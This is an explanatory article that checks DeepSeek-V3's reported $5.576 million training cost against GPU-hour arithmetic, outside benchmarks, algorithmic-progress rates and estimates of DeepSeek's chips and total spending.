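# DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million training cost and the dispute over it

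## How did DeepSeek arrive at $5.576 million, and is the figure believable?

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, that Liang Wenfeng, a co-founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer, spun off from the fund in 2023. In December 2024 the company released DeepSeek-V3, a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), with a technical report that put its training cost at $5.576 million. In January 2025 it released DeepSeek-R1, which uses the same base model as V3 with further training in working through problems step by step before answering. R1 scored about as well as OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and made DeepSeek famous within days. Many people then took the $5.6 million as the full cost of catching up with the American leaders, and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by about 17% in a day.

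Much of the argument since then has confused three amounts: the cost of one training run, the cost of developing a model, and a company's total spending. DeepSeek's figure is the cost of one training run. Whether that figure is believable is a narrower question than the one that worried investors, and it can be answered mostly with arithmetic.

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts. The training text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most of the computing goes into pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in text containing trillions of them. V3 then went through two shorter stages: context extension, which increased the amount of text the model can handle at once to 128,000 tokens, and post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour and reasoning. All this runs on GPUs, graphics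 processors that also suit AI, and is usually measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export controls. The H800 has the same computing power for AI training as the H100 but slower links between chips. Both belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation.

### From GPU-hours to dollars

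The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the GPU-hours for each training stage in a cost table and converts them to dollars at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The last two columns of the table below apply other rental prices to the same hours.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | At $2 (DeepSeek's assumption) | At $1 | At $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328M | $2.664M | $7.992M |
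| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238M | $0.119M | $0.357M |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010M | $0.005M | $0.015M |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576M | $2.788M | $8.364M |

The $5.576 million is an estimate of what renting the chips would have cost, not a sum that anyone paid. DeepSeek trained the model on its own cluster of 2,048 H800s, reported the GPU-hours it used, and multiplied them by a rental price.

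DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour looks fair. In *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel and Nishball (2025) put the cost of owning and running an H100 at $1.42 an hour before any rental margin. At that rate, V3's hours come to just under $4 million. Using a different plausible rental price could therefore change the total by a few million dollars in either direction, but would not raise it to $50 million.

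The table covers only the final training run, which produced the released model. In the same paragraph, DeepSeek says it excluded the cost of "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment is a test run that changes or removes one part of a design to see what it contributes. Gregory Allen also said in written testimony to the US House science committee that the figure covers only the final run, but he listed post-training among the excluded costs, and the table includes it.

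The post-training entry is very small, equal to about two and a half hours on the whole cluster. This may be partly because DeepSeek distilled some of V3's reasoning ability from an early model in the R1 series, meaning it trained V3 on that model's outputs. The table has no entry for training the R1-series model.

### Does the arithmetic hold?

DeepSeek reported that each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, which is 88 hours, or 3.7 days, on 2,048 chips. At that rate, pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens would have taken about 54 days and used the 2.664 million GPU-hours in the table. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the hardware, gives the cluster's speed on this model as 272.8 billion tokens a day, which also comes to 54 days. That paper also came from DeepSeek, so the match shows only that the company's account is consistent.

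A harder test is whether the chips could have done that much work in the time. V3 is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. The model has 671 billion parameters in all, but a given token uses only 37 billion of them, the active parameters. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token: two to run the token through the model (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to work out how each parameter should change. The unit for such operations is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. For V3's pre-training this gives

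6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

To complete the training operations in the reported 2.664 million GPU-hours, or 9.6 billion GPU-seconds, each chip must have averaged about 340 trillion operations a second.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, ran this check in January 2025. It compared the required speed with the chip's peak speed in FP8, the 8-bit number format that DeepSeek used for most of the heavy multiplication. In theory, FP8 doubles the speed of the usual 16-bit arithmetic, and Epoch took the peak to be 1,500 trillion operations a second. On that assumption, the training run reached about 23% of the chip's peak speed, a share known as its utilization.

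That utilization is modest, which supports DeepSeek's figure. If the company had hidden most of its GPU-hours, its implied utilization would be suspiciously high, because too few chips would appear to have done too much work. Epoch concluded that the reported costs were in line with what one would expect for this architecture and that there was no evidence of under-reporting. If anything, it was puzzled that the run had cost so much.

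Epoch's calculation includes the doubtful assumption that DeepSeek used the PCIe variant of the H800, a slower card that plugs into a standard server slot. Section 3.1 of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes servers with eight GPUs joined by NVLink and NVSwitch, Nvidia's fast links and switches, which suggests the faster SXM variant. Zhao and colleagues later confirmed this. The speeds and percentages in their paper imply a 16-bit peak of about 989 trillion operations a second, and therefore nearly 2,000 trillion in FP8. With that FP8 peak, Epoch's method gives a utilization of about 17%.

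The exact percentage depends on which operations are counted and which peak speed they are compared with. Zhao and colleagues include the operations that relate tokens to one another, which the rule of six leaves out, and arrive at 385 to 432 trillion operations a second. They report this as 39% to 44% of the 16-bit peak, and it is 19% to 22% of the FP8 peak. Neither peak is quite the right comparison, because DeepSeek kept some parts of the calculation in higher precision. But the correction to Epoch's assumption makes the claim easier to believe, because the faster chip could do the work at a smaller fraction of its peak speed. At full FP8 speed, 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 460,000 GPU-hours, and DeepSeek reported nearly six times that.

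Epoch attributed the large loss of speed to communication between chips. DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 GPUs, so at nearly every layer the data for a token had to travel to other chips and back. Epoch calculated that sending two bytes for each of 7,168 numbers to 8 experts, in 58 layers, for 14.8 trillion tokens, would produce about 10²⁰ bytes of traffic. If all of it crossed the slower network between servers, the outward trip alone would take more than 11 days. Adding the return trip, and then the same again for the stage that computes the adjustments, could bring communication to more than the whole 55 days. DeepSeek avoided this by sending much of the data while the chips were computing and by keeping more of the traffic inside each server, but some loss was hard to avoid.

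Some doubters instead questioned whether 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP was enough to train a model this good. Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much computing and does clearly worse on benchmarks. Epoch attributed the gap to algorithmic progress, which over time reduces the computing needed to reach a given level of performance.

### Later checks from outside

Two later sources provide numbers from outside DeepSeek to compare with its own. In *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, Press (2025) applied general formulas for the compute needed to train language models to V3's dimensions. Press estimated 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, compared with the reported 2.8 million GPU-hours. Press called the agreement "remarkably good" and concluded that V3 followed the usual scaling laws.

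Some of that agreement is luck, because two of Press's choices largely cancel out. Press counts a multiplication and an addition together as one operation, which roughly halves the total compared with the rule of six. Press also assumes that most of the training used passages of 32,000 tokens, which adds a good deal of computation, but DeepSeek moved to that length only after pre-training. The estimate is still evidence that the reported hours are about the right size, but it is too rough to confirm them to within 10% or 20%.

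Measured speeds are better evidence. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), by Nvidia's engineers, reports training a model with V3's architecture on 1,024 H100s in FP8 at 1,412 tokens a second per GPU. DeepSeek's figures imply about 1,543. At Nvidia's speed, pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens would take about 2.9 million GPU-hours, 9% more than DeepSeek reported. That would add roughly half a million dollars at $2 an hour.

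DeepSeek was faster despite using the chip with the slower links, but its engineers had designed V3 around that particular cluster, while Nvidia was tuning general-purpose software and described its results as a snapshot that would improve. The test was also not fully independent, since the H100 setup used DeepEP, a communication library that DeepSeek had published. In its benchmark, Nvidia forced an even spread of tokens across the experts, which uses the hardware more efficiently than real training does. Even so, Nvidia, which makes the chips, came within a tenth of DeepSeek's speed. Anyone who claims that V3 secretly needed several times the reported hours would have to explain why the two speeds were so close.

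### What outsiders cannot verify

All of these checks rely on DeepSeek's own figure for the amount of training text. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a competitor, discussed the cost in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He accepted the $6 million at face value but noted in a footnote that outsiders can verify the model's size and not the number of training tokens. They can check the size because DeepSeek published the model. Epoch, for example, used the dimensions in the public configuration file to calculate that the experts that tokens are routed to have 653 billion parameters, which fits a total of 671 billion. The finished model contains no comparable record of how much text it was trained on.

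Training cost rises in proportion to tokens, so if DeepSeek had used twice as many, pre-training would have taken about 5.3 million GPU-hours and cost $10.7 million. That would still be cheap by American companies' standards. Amodei put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, at a few tens of millions of dollars. But there is no particular reason to think DeepSeek used that many tokens. Epoch considered 14.8 trillion reasonable for a model of this scale, and Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model of the time, trained on about 15 trillion.

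Outsiders also have only DeepSeek's word that it never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model and repeat part of the training, which would have added hours. The type of chip is in dispute too. According to a Reuters story carried by CTV News, US officials said in June 2025 that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s obtained despite the export controls, while Nvidia said that the company had used lawfully acquired H800s. The difference matters a lot for the legality of the purchase but little for the cost of this run, because the two chips compute at the same speed.

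### The added cost of R1

DeepSeek gave no cost for R1 when it released the model. It disclosed one in September 2025, in a supplement to the peer-reviewed version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) published in Nature, again assuming a price of $2 per GPU-hour. R1's extra training relied on reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers to a question and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. DeepSeek used this method to train first a trial model, R1-Zero, and then R1 itself.

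| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating data for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The hours in the table match the text, which describes 512 H800s running for about 198 hours and then for about 80. As with V3, the table leaves out preparatory work. DeepSeek first tried the method on a smaller model of 30 billion parameters using older A100 chips, and the table counts only H800s.

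The $294,000 covered only the step from V3's base model to R1. Adding the cost of V3 gives a total of roughly $5.9 million. Press coverage did not always make this clear. CTV News's Reuters story gave $294,000 as the cost of training R1 without mentioning V3. It also quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that training foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million, which set the last stage of one model's training against the whole training of others. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of Nature's news story, explained that the money came on top of about $6 million for the base model, but the line under its headline gave the cost of making the model as $300,000.

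In January, Epoch had estimated that R1's added training cost about $1 million, more than three times the later figure. Epoch said its main uncertainty was how many answers the model produced at each training step. Based on DeepSeek's earlier work, it guessed 1,024 questions with 64 answers each, or about 65,000 in total. The published paper gives 32 questions with 16 answers each, or 512 in total.

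Epoch's guess was more than a hundred times too high, but its estimate missed by far less, so a second error must have offset most of the first. Epoch assumed that the chips would work about as efficiently in reinforcement learning as in pre-training. With the real number of answers and steps, and Epoch's other assumptions, including answers of about 4,000 tokens, R1-Zero would have needed only about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Over 101,000 GPU-hours, that is about 17 trillion operations a second per chip, a twentieth of the rate in V3's pre-training. The true rate was probably higher, since DeepSeek allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens and later twice that. Still, producing long answers one token at a time leaves much of a chip idle, and R1's training seems to have been small in scale and rather inefficient.

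## What made the run cheap, and was it ahead of the trend?

V3 was cheap mainly because it needs little arithmetic per token. A comparison with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, makes this visible, because Meta published both the size of the run and the time it took. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta describes a dense model, meaning that every token passes through all 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule of six gives

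6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is also Meta's own figure. The model card from Meta puts the training time at 30.84 million hours on H100s, which compute at the same speed as DeepSeek's H800s.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 405 billion | 10.9 |
| Pre-training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 1.05 |
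| Pre-training FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11.5 |
| GPU-hours | 2.79 million | 30.84 million | 11.1 |
| FLOP per second per chip | about 330 trillion | about 340 trillion | 1.04 |

Each chip performed almost the same number of operations per hour in DeepSeek's run as in Meta's, so nearly the whole gap comes from the difference in active parameters. At $2 per chip-hour, Meta's run would have cost about $62 million.

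DeepSeek tested the base versions of both models, before post-training, and V3 scored higher on most benchmarks. It scored 87.1 to Llama's 84.4 on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, and 61.6 to 49.0 on competition mathematics. Llama was slightly better at predicting ordinary text and clearly better on one reading comprehension test. Some of V3's margins may depend on how DeepSeek ran the tests. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, DeepSeek reports 64.4 for V3 and 52.8 for Llama, but Meta reports 61.6 for Llama, using prompts that let the model reason before answering. Even so, V3 was at least roughly as good as a model that took 11 times as much computing to train.

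### Fewer operations per token

V3 has 61 layers. Each layer has an attention stage, which relates tokens to one another, followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. In 58 of the layers, DeepSeek replaced the feed-forward network with 257 smaller ones, called experts. One, the shared expert, processes every token. The layer scores each of the other 256, the routed experts, on how well it suits the token, sends the token to the eight with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs, weighted by those scores.

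Each expert has about 44 million parameters, so nine experts in each of 58 layers total about 23 billion. The remaining 14 billion active parameters are in parts that every token uses, mainly attention. Sending every token through all 671 billion parameters would have taken 18 times as much arithmetic.

Noam Shazeer and colleagues had already described sparse mixtures of experts for language models in 2017. DeepSeek's variation uses many small experts and sets some aside as shared. The company had tried this earlier on DeepSeek-V2, which used 21 billion of its 236 billion parameters for each token. Meta also knew about mixtures of experts, but chose a dense model because it expected training to be more stable. DeepSeek reports that V3's training had no irrecoverable spikes in error.

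A low number of active parameters does not by itself make a good model, as Epoch AI's comparison with the smaller Llama 3 70B showed. Meta's model card lists 7.0 million GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 70B, 2.5 times V3's total, but the chat version scored 66.4 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 75.9 for V3's. Epoch attributed the difference mostly to architecture but suspected that DeepSeek also had better data. That is plausible because DeepSeek had increased the share of mathematics and programming text after V2, but none of its published experiments separates the effect of the data from that of the design.

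### Keeping the chips busy

The table shows nearly equal speeds for DeepSeek's and Meta's chips, although DeepSeek mostly used FP8, which is faster than BF16, the 16-bit format Meta used. FP8 did not put DeepSeek's chips ahead because a mixture of experts loses so much time to communication. Without FP8 and careful scheduling, that lost time would have offset part of the mixture of experts' reduction in computation.

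FP8 uses only eight bits per number, so it can represent only a narrow range of values. The usual remedy is to rescale a whole table of numbers so that the largest one fits, but a single extreme value can then squeeze the others towards zero. DeepSeek instead rescaled small groups separately, using groups of 128 numbers for the data passing through the model and blocks of 128 by 128 for the parameters. It also found that the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when adding up FP8 products. In a test with sums of 4,096 terms, this caused errors of up to nearly 2%, so DeepSeek moved the running totals to more precise circuits after every 128 terms. Attention and a few other sensitive parts stayed in higher precision.

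To check that FP8 did no harm, DeepSeek trained two smaller models in both FP8 and BF16, one of about 16 billion parameters on 1.33 trillion tokens and one of about 230 billion on roughly 0.9 trillion. For both models, the training error with FP8 stayed within 0.25% of the error with BF16, which DeepSeek considers within normal random variation. This is good evidence, although the larger test used about a third of V3's parameters and a sixteenth of its text. When DeepSeek rescaled one kind of data in coarser blocks, however, training of a 16-billion-parameter model broke down.

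DeepSeek says it was the first to show that FP8 training works on an extremely large model. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), also from SemiAnalysis, says that leading American labs had been training in FP8 for some time, but it names no models. Both statements can be true if the American labs did not publish their methods.

DeepSeek designed the scheduling method, DualPipe, borrowing from earlier schedules. By DeepSeek's estimate, communication between the experts took about as long as the computation, so chips that did the two in turn would have been idle about half the time. The model's layers sat on 16 successive groups of chips, and each batch of text passed forward through them to produce predictions and then backward to work out how to adjust the model. DualPipe feeds batches in from both ends, so a chip can compute on a batch going one way while it sends data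 for a batch going the other.

This required setting aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication and holding two copies of the parameters. DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four servers and sent the data to them in FP8, which halved the outbound traffic. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* does not compare runs with and without DualPipe, so the time it saved is unknown, but it could at most have halved the training time.

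### Learning more from the same computing

Two other methods made the model better for a given number of GPU-hours. The first balances the load across experts. If the router sends too many tokens to a few experts, the chips that hold them are overloaded while others sit idle, and the rarely used experts learn little. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a strong penalty pushes tokens towards less suitable experts.

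DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias, a number added to its score when the router picks the top eight. After each training step, the system lowered the bias of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raised that of underused ones by the same amount. The bias affects only which experts are picked, not how much weight their results carry. DeepSeek also kept a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single passage.

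Replacing the penalty with the bias in a 229-billion-parameter model raised its score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 40.2 to 46.3, and its score on school mathematics problems from 70.7 to 74.5. Its MMLU score fell by about a point. Another experiment suggests that the bias was not essential. On models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, a penalty worked just as well once DeepSeek applied it across a whole batch of text rather than within each passage. The gain seems to come from letting some experts specialise, for example in code, as long as the load evens out over the batch.

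The other method, multi-token prediction, trains the model to predict the token after next as well as the next one. An extra module makes the further prediction during training, and DeepSeek can remove it afterwards. Fabian Gloeckle and colleagues had published a version of the idea earlier in 2024, and Patel and colleagues say that DeepSeek used it at a new scale. In the ablation on a large model, the HumanEval score rose from 44.5 to 53.7. Most other scores changed by two points or less, and MMLU again fell slightly.

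Multi-head latent attention, which interested many American labs, did much less to reduce the training cost. When a model writes an answer, it keeps data about all the earlier tokens in memory so that it does not have to process them again. Latent attention compresses this data, by about 93% compared with standard attention according to Patel and colleagues, which makes the model cheaper to run. Training does not need this stored data because it processes whole passages at once. The method may also have improved V3's quality, as DeepSeek's experiments on V2 suggested, but Epoch was unsure how far to trust those experiments.

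### Amodei's argument that V3 was on trend

Llama 3.1 405B is a flattering comparison for DeepSeek, because Meta had deliberately chosen a conservative design. Amodei compared V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, and argued in January 2025 that its cost was nothing out of the ordinary. His argument runs as follows:

1. The cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year.
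2. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier, so an equally good model should by now cost three to four times less.
3. V3 was weaker than Sonnet and GPT-4o, by about a factor of two on the scaling curve. In other words, a model of V3's quality should need only about half the computing of one that matched them.
4. A cost about eight times lower would therefore be "totally normal".

Eight times $5.576 million is about $45 million, so on these assumptions V3 beat the trend only if Sonnet, the older model, cost more than that. Amodei says only that Sonnet cost "a few $10M's". If it cost $30 million, V3 was 5.4 times cheaper and slightly behind the trend, and if it cost $50 million, V3 was slightly ahead. Amodei, who knows the number, concluded that V3 was on trend at best.

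Amodei's own dates weaken this a little. DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024, not at the end of January, and he describes the American models it came close to as 7 to 10 months older. Costs that fall fourfold a year would fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 over that period. With the extra factor of two, the break-even cost drops to between $25 million and $35 million, which "a few" tens of millions could easily cover.

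The factor of two is also a guess, although Amodei called it generous to DeepSeek. In DeepSeek's tests, Sonnet did better on real software problems (50.8 to 42.0) and difficult science questions (65.0 to 59.1), while V3 was far ahead on a mathematics competition (39.2 to 16.0). V3's mathematics had benefited from distillation, so these scores overstate the base model's ability. But someone who cared mostly about mathematics could reasonably drop the factor of two, which would halve the break-even cost.

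Amodei also had an interest in the answer. He runs a competitor, and he wrote the essay to defend export controls on chips, which would have been harder if DeepSeek had found a way to do without those chips. His premises are therefore worth checking, and the two most important, the rate and the factor of two, are his own estimates.

Patel and colleagues accepted much of the same reasoning and expected costs to fall perhaps another fivefold by the end of 2025. They still credited DeepSeek with reaching this combination of cost and ability first. Epoch's best guess was that DeepSeek remained about six months behind the leading American labs in software efficiency. Those labs do not publish their training costs, so it is hard to settle who was first. DeepSeek was at least the first to show such a low cost publicly, and Amodei agreed that a Chinese company had never before been the first to do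 so. He told the newsletter ChinaTalk that what was new was that another competitor had arrived.

### How fast do training costs fall?

Amodei's fourfold rate was close to the published estimates of the time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a threefold yearly gain from algorithmic progress and a 1.3-fold gain from cheaper hardware, which multiply to about four. But the threefold figure came from a study of models from 2012 to 2023.

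Later work points to a faster rate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. By combining the capability estimates with data on training compute, they could separate the effect of better software from that of more computing. A summary from Epoch AI, where several of them work, gives the result: reaching the same capability takes about six times less training compute each year. With a full year between the models and the same factor of two, that moves the break-even cost to about $67 million.

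Comparisons with "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" are also imprecise, because Anthropic released two versions under that name. On this scale, the October 2024 version, which DeepSeek used in its tests, scores 0.16 higher than the June version. That is about three and a half months of progress at the leading models' pace of 0.55 a year.

A much higher estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk. It finds that the computing needed to match an existing level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. This measure is relevant because DeepSeek was catching up with existing models. But a commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the result depends mostly on Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of computing to make up for inefficient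 methods. Later models could easily beat them, which makes the rate look high.

In December 2026 Anthropic published the pretraining loss of its own models over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. The loss falls over time, as it does in the data OpenAI released a month earlier. Both more computing and better methods lower the loss, so the curves alone do not give a yearly rate of algorithmic progress.

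The table shows what the older model would need to have cost for V3 to beat the trend, at each rate and for different gaps between the two training runs. All the figures use Amodei's factor of two.

| Yearly fall in cost | 7 months apart | 10 months apart | 12 months apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $21M | $28M | $33M |
| 4-fold (Amodei) | $25M | $35M | $45M |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | $32M | $50M | $67M |
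| 16-fold (MIRI's lower figure) | $56M | $112M | $178M |

Measured against a model that cost a few tens of millions of dollars, V3 is on the trend or somewhat behind it at the sixfold rate. It is clearly ahead only at the slower rates or if its quality is rated higher, and then by a factor of about two, rather than the factor of 11 implied by the comparison with Llama.

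## What did the figure leave out, and how much did DeepSeek spend?

The $5.576 million figure excludes the experiments behind the design, as DeepSeek said. It also excludes failed runs, data collection and cleaning, salaries, and idle chip time. Bank of America called the figure "misleading" for omitting research, experiments and data, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

The cost of experiments adds up quickly. For the larger of its two FP8 checks, DeepSeek trained a model of about 230 billion parameters twice, on roughly 0.9 trillion tokens each time. If the model used 21 billion parameters per token, as the similar-sized DeepSeek-V2 did, each run took about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3.4% of V3's pre-training compute. At V3's training speed and $2 per GPU-hour, the two runs would have cost about $370,000, more than DeepSeek reported for all of R1's extra training. DeepSeek ran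 many other tests, and Patel and colleagues say that latent attention alone took a team several months to develop.

They also estimate that DeepSeek had about 150 staff in January 2025 and mention alleged pay offers of more than $1.3 million to promising candidates. Even at an average salary of $100,000, 150 people would cost $15 million a year, nearly three times the V3 figure.

### Why the price of the chips cannot simply be added

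The $5.6 million figure assumes an hourly rent for the chips, which already includes a share of their purchase price because owners who rent out chips have to recover it. Adding what DeepSeek paid for its hardware would therefore count part of that cost twice.

The estimates from Patel and colleagues imply a price of about $32,000 per chip, including the server around it. At that price, the 2,048 chips that trained V3 cost about $66 million. Over four years of constant use, the purchase price comes to 91 cents per chip per hour, and the rest of the $2 hourly rate pays for electricity, the building and the owner's profit. Training V3 occupied each chip for about 57 days, or 4% of the four years. The run's share of the purchase price is therefore about $2.5 million, which the $5.576 million already includes. Adding the full $66 million would count that share twice and include four years of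 hardware costs for a two-month run.

Rent does understate an owner's costs in one way, because a renter can stop paying when the work is done, while an owner has already paid for chips that may sit idle. If DeepSeek's cluster did useful work only half the time, the hardware cost of each useful hour would double.

### The 50,000 chips

The best-known estimate of DeepSeek's hardware comes from SemiAnalysis. On 31 January 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that they believed the company had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. The rest were apparently H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia could still sell to China, and DeepSeek had many of those on order. Patel and colleagues estimated capital expenditure on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. They said they were confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500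 million on hardware in its history.

All of these are outside estimates, and the chip count rests on SemiAnalysis's own model of the chip market. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek's Breakthrough Is "Fully" Compliant With US Export Restrictions* recounts an earlier, cruder claim, made by Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, and endorsed by Elon Musk, that DeepSeek held about 50,000 H100s. Amodei also said "50,000 H100's" in interviews, then corrected himself in his essay. He took the mix of chips from SemiAnalysis and added that nobody could be certain of the total, so his essay doesn't independently confirm it. He put the cost of the chips at around $1 billion.

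SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost $1.6 billion and that operating them cost $944 million, which probably covers several years. Spread over four years of constant use by 50,000 chips, the two amounts come to $1.45 per chip-hour. That is almost the same as the $1.42 that SemiAnalysis later gave for owning and running an H100, and below the $2 that DeepSeek assumed. SemiAnalysis's estimate is therefore compatible with DeepSeek's $5.6 million, which covers only V3's training on about 4% of the estimated fleet for two months.

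The cost of the fleet covers more than V3, because DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, and the two companies used them for trading, answering users' questions and research as well as training. Patel and colleagues argued that a company needs far more than $6 million before it can do a $6 million run, not that V3 cost $1.6 billion. Their argument seems right even if their chip count is well off.

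The H100s are the most contentious part of the estimate. The United States has banned their export to China since their release, so Amodei reasoned that any H100s DeepSeek had must have been smuggled. Nvidia said on 27 January 2025 that DeepSeek's work used "compute that is fully export control compliant", quoted in The Edge Malaysia's *Nvidia says DeepSeek advances prove need for more of its chips* (2025). The H800s that DeepSeek named in its paper complied, because Nvidia could sell them to China until October 2023. But Nvidia did not say how many chips DeepSeek used, and its statement may not cover every chip available to DeepSeek or High-Flyer.

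In a January letter to the Commerce Department, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) wrote that DeepSeek runs on restricted Nvidia chips and that Nvidia's engineers had helped the company train more efficiently. If they did so before the V3 run, the figure also leaves out the cost of their time. According to Nvidia records quoted in the letter, V3 needed only 2.788 million H800 hours. The same sentence appears in the summary of DeepSeek's own technical report, so Nvidia's staff were probably repeating it rather than confirming it independently.

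### How much research usually lies behind a final run

A better way to estimate V3's development cost is to use the share of research compute spending that other companies devote to final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated this share for three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. For OpenAI, they used an earlier estimate by Epoch AI, which also published their study. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, they used spending the companies disclosed when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

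Neither Chinese company disclosed the cost of its final runs, so Denain and Wu estimated it from the FLOP needed to train each released model. They assumed that GPUs rented for $1.50 to $3 an hour and that utilization was mostly between 15% and 35%. They also counted models released up to a quarter after the spending period, since research comes before release. The last column below applies each company's share to V3's $5.576 million.

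| Company and period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied research compute for V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $58M |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $45M |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $25M |

The range of $25 million to $58 million is an illustration, not an estimate of what DeepSeek spent. The shares cover everything a company released in a year, and DeepSeek released other models in 2024 that used some of the same research. The shares are also uncertain. About 40% of MiniMax's final-run spending is for a single video model, whose cost Denain and Wu could place only between $5 million and $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, its share falls to about 12%.

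DeepSeek may also have split its spending between experiments and the final run differently from other companies. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments because they can see what has worked for others. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai does not. DeepSeek was behind the leading American labs, which should have saved it some research, but it also did a lot of original engineering to make the final run cheap. If a company spends more on experiments to shorten its final run, that run makes up a smaller share of its total spending, so dividing the run's cost by another company's share gives too low a total.

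The range also covers only computing. In Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending, staff cost about a third as much as research compute at MiniMax and about two fifths as much at Z.ai. Similar proportions at DeepSeek would raise the total but leave it in the tens of millions of dollars, which is several times the headline figure and a small fraction of $1.6 billion.

### What DeepSeek reportedly spent in 2025 and 2026

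DeepSeek has not published accounts. In August 2026 The Information reported some of its finances in *DeepSeek's Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025*, citing two people with knowledge of them. According to Zhang's summary of that report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*, DeepSeek spent about 1.2 billion yuan (roughly $170 million) on AI infrastructure in 2025 and about 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) in the first seven months of 2026. Both sums combine renting servers with buying chips and other equipment.

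The $1.6 billion matches SemiAnalysis's figure only by coincidence. SemiAnalysis estimated the cost of hardware that DeepSeek had or had ordered by January 2025, while The Information reported money spent a year or more later. DeepSeek finished training V3 in December 2024, so none of the reported spending paid for that run.

Zhang also gives DeepSeek's net loss for 2025 as 935 million yuan. Revenue was only about 50 million, so total costs were probably a little under 1 billion yuan, or about $140 million. Writing off $1.6 billion of servers over four years would cost $400 million a year, so DeepSeek can hardly have carried the whole earlier fleet on its own books. But Patel and colleagues wrote only that DeepSeek had access to the chips, and High-Flyer may have paid for many of them. The H20s on order may also never have arrived. The reported spending therefore neither confirms nor refutes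 the estimate of 50,000 chips.

DeepSeek's reported infrastructure spending counts against Amodei's view that the company's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American labs, at least for 2025. Epoch AI, also working from reports in The Information, estimates that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on computing that year, about 40 times as much. The comparison is somewhat unfair because DeepSeek was still using chips paid for earlier, but those chips are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

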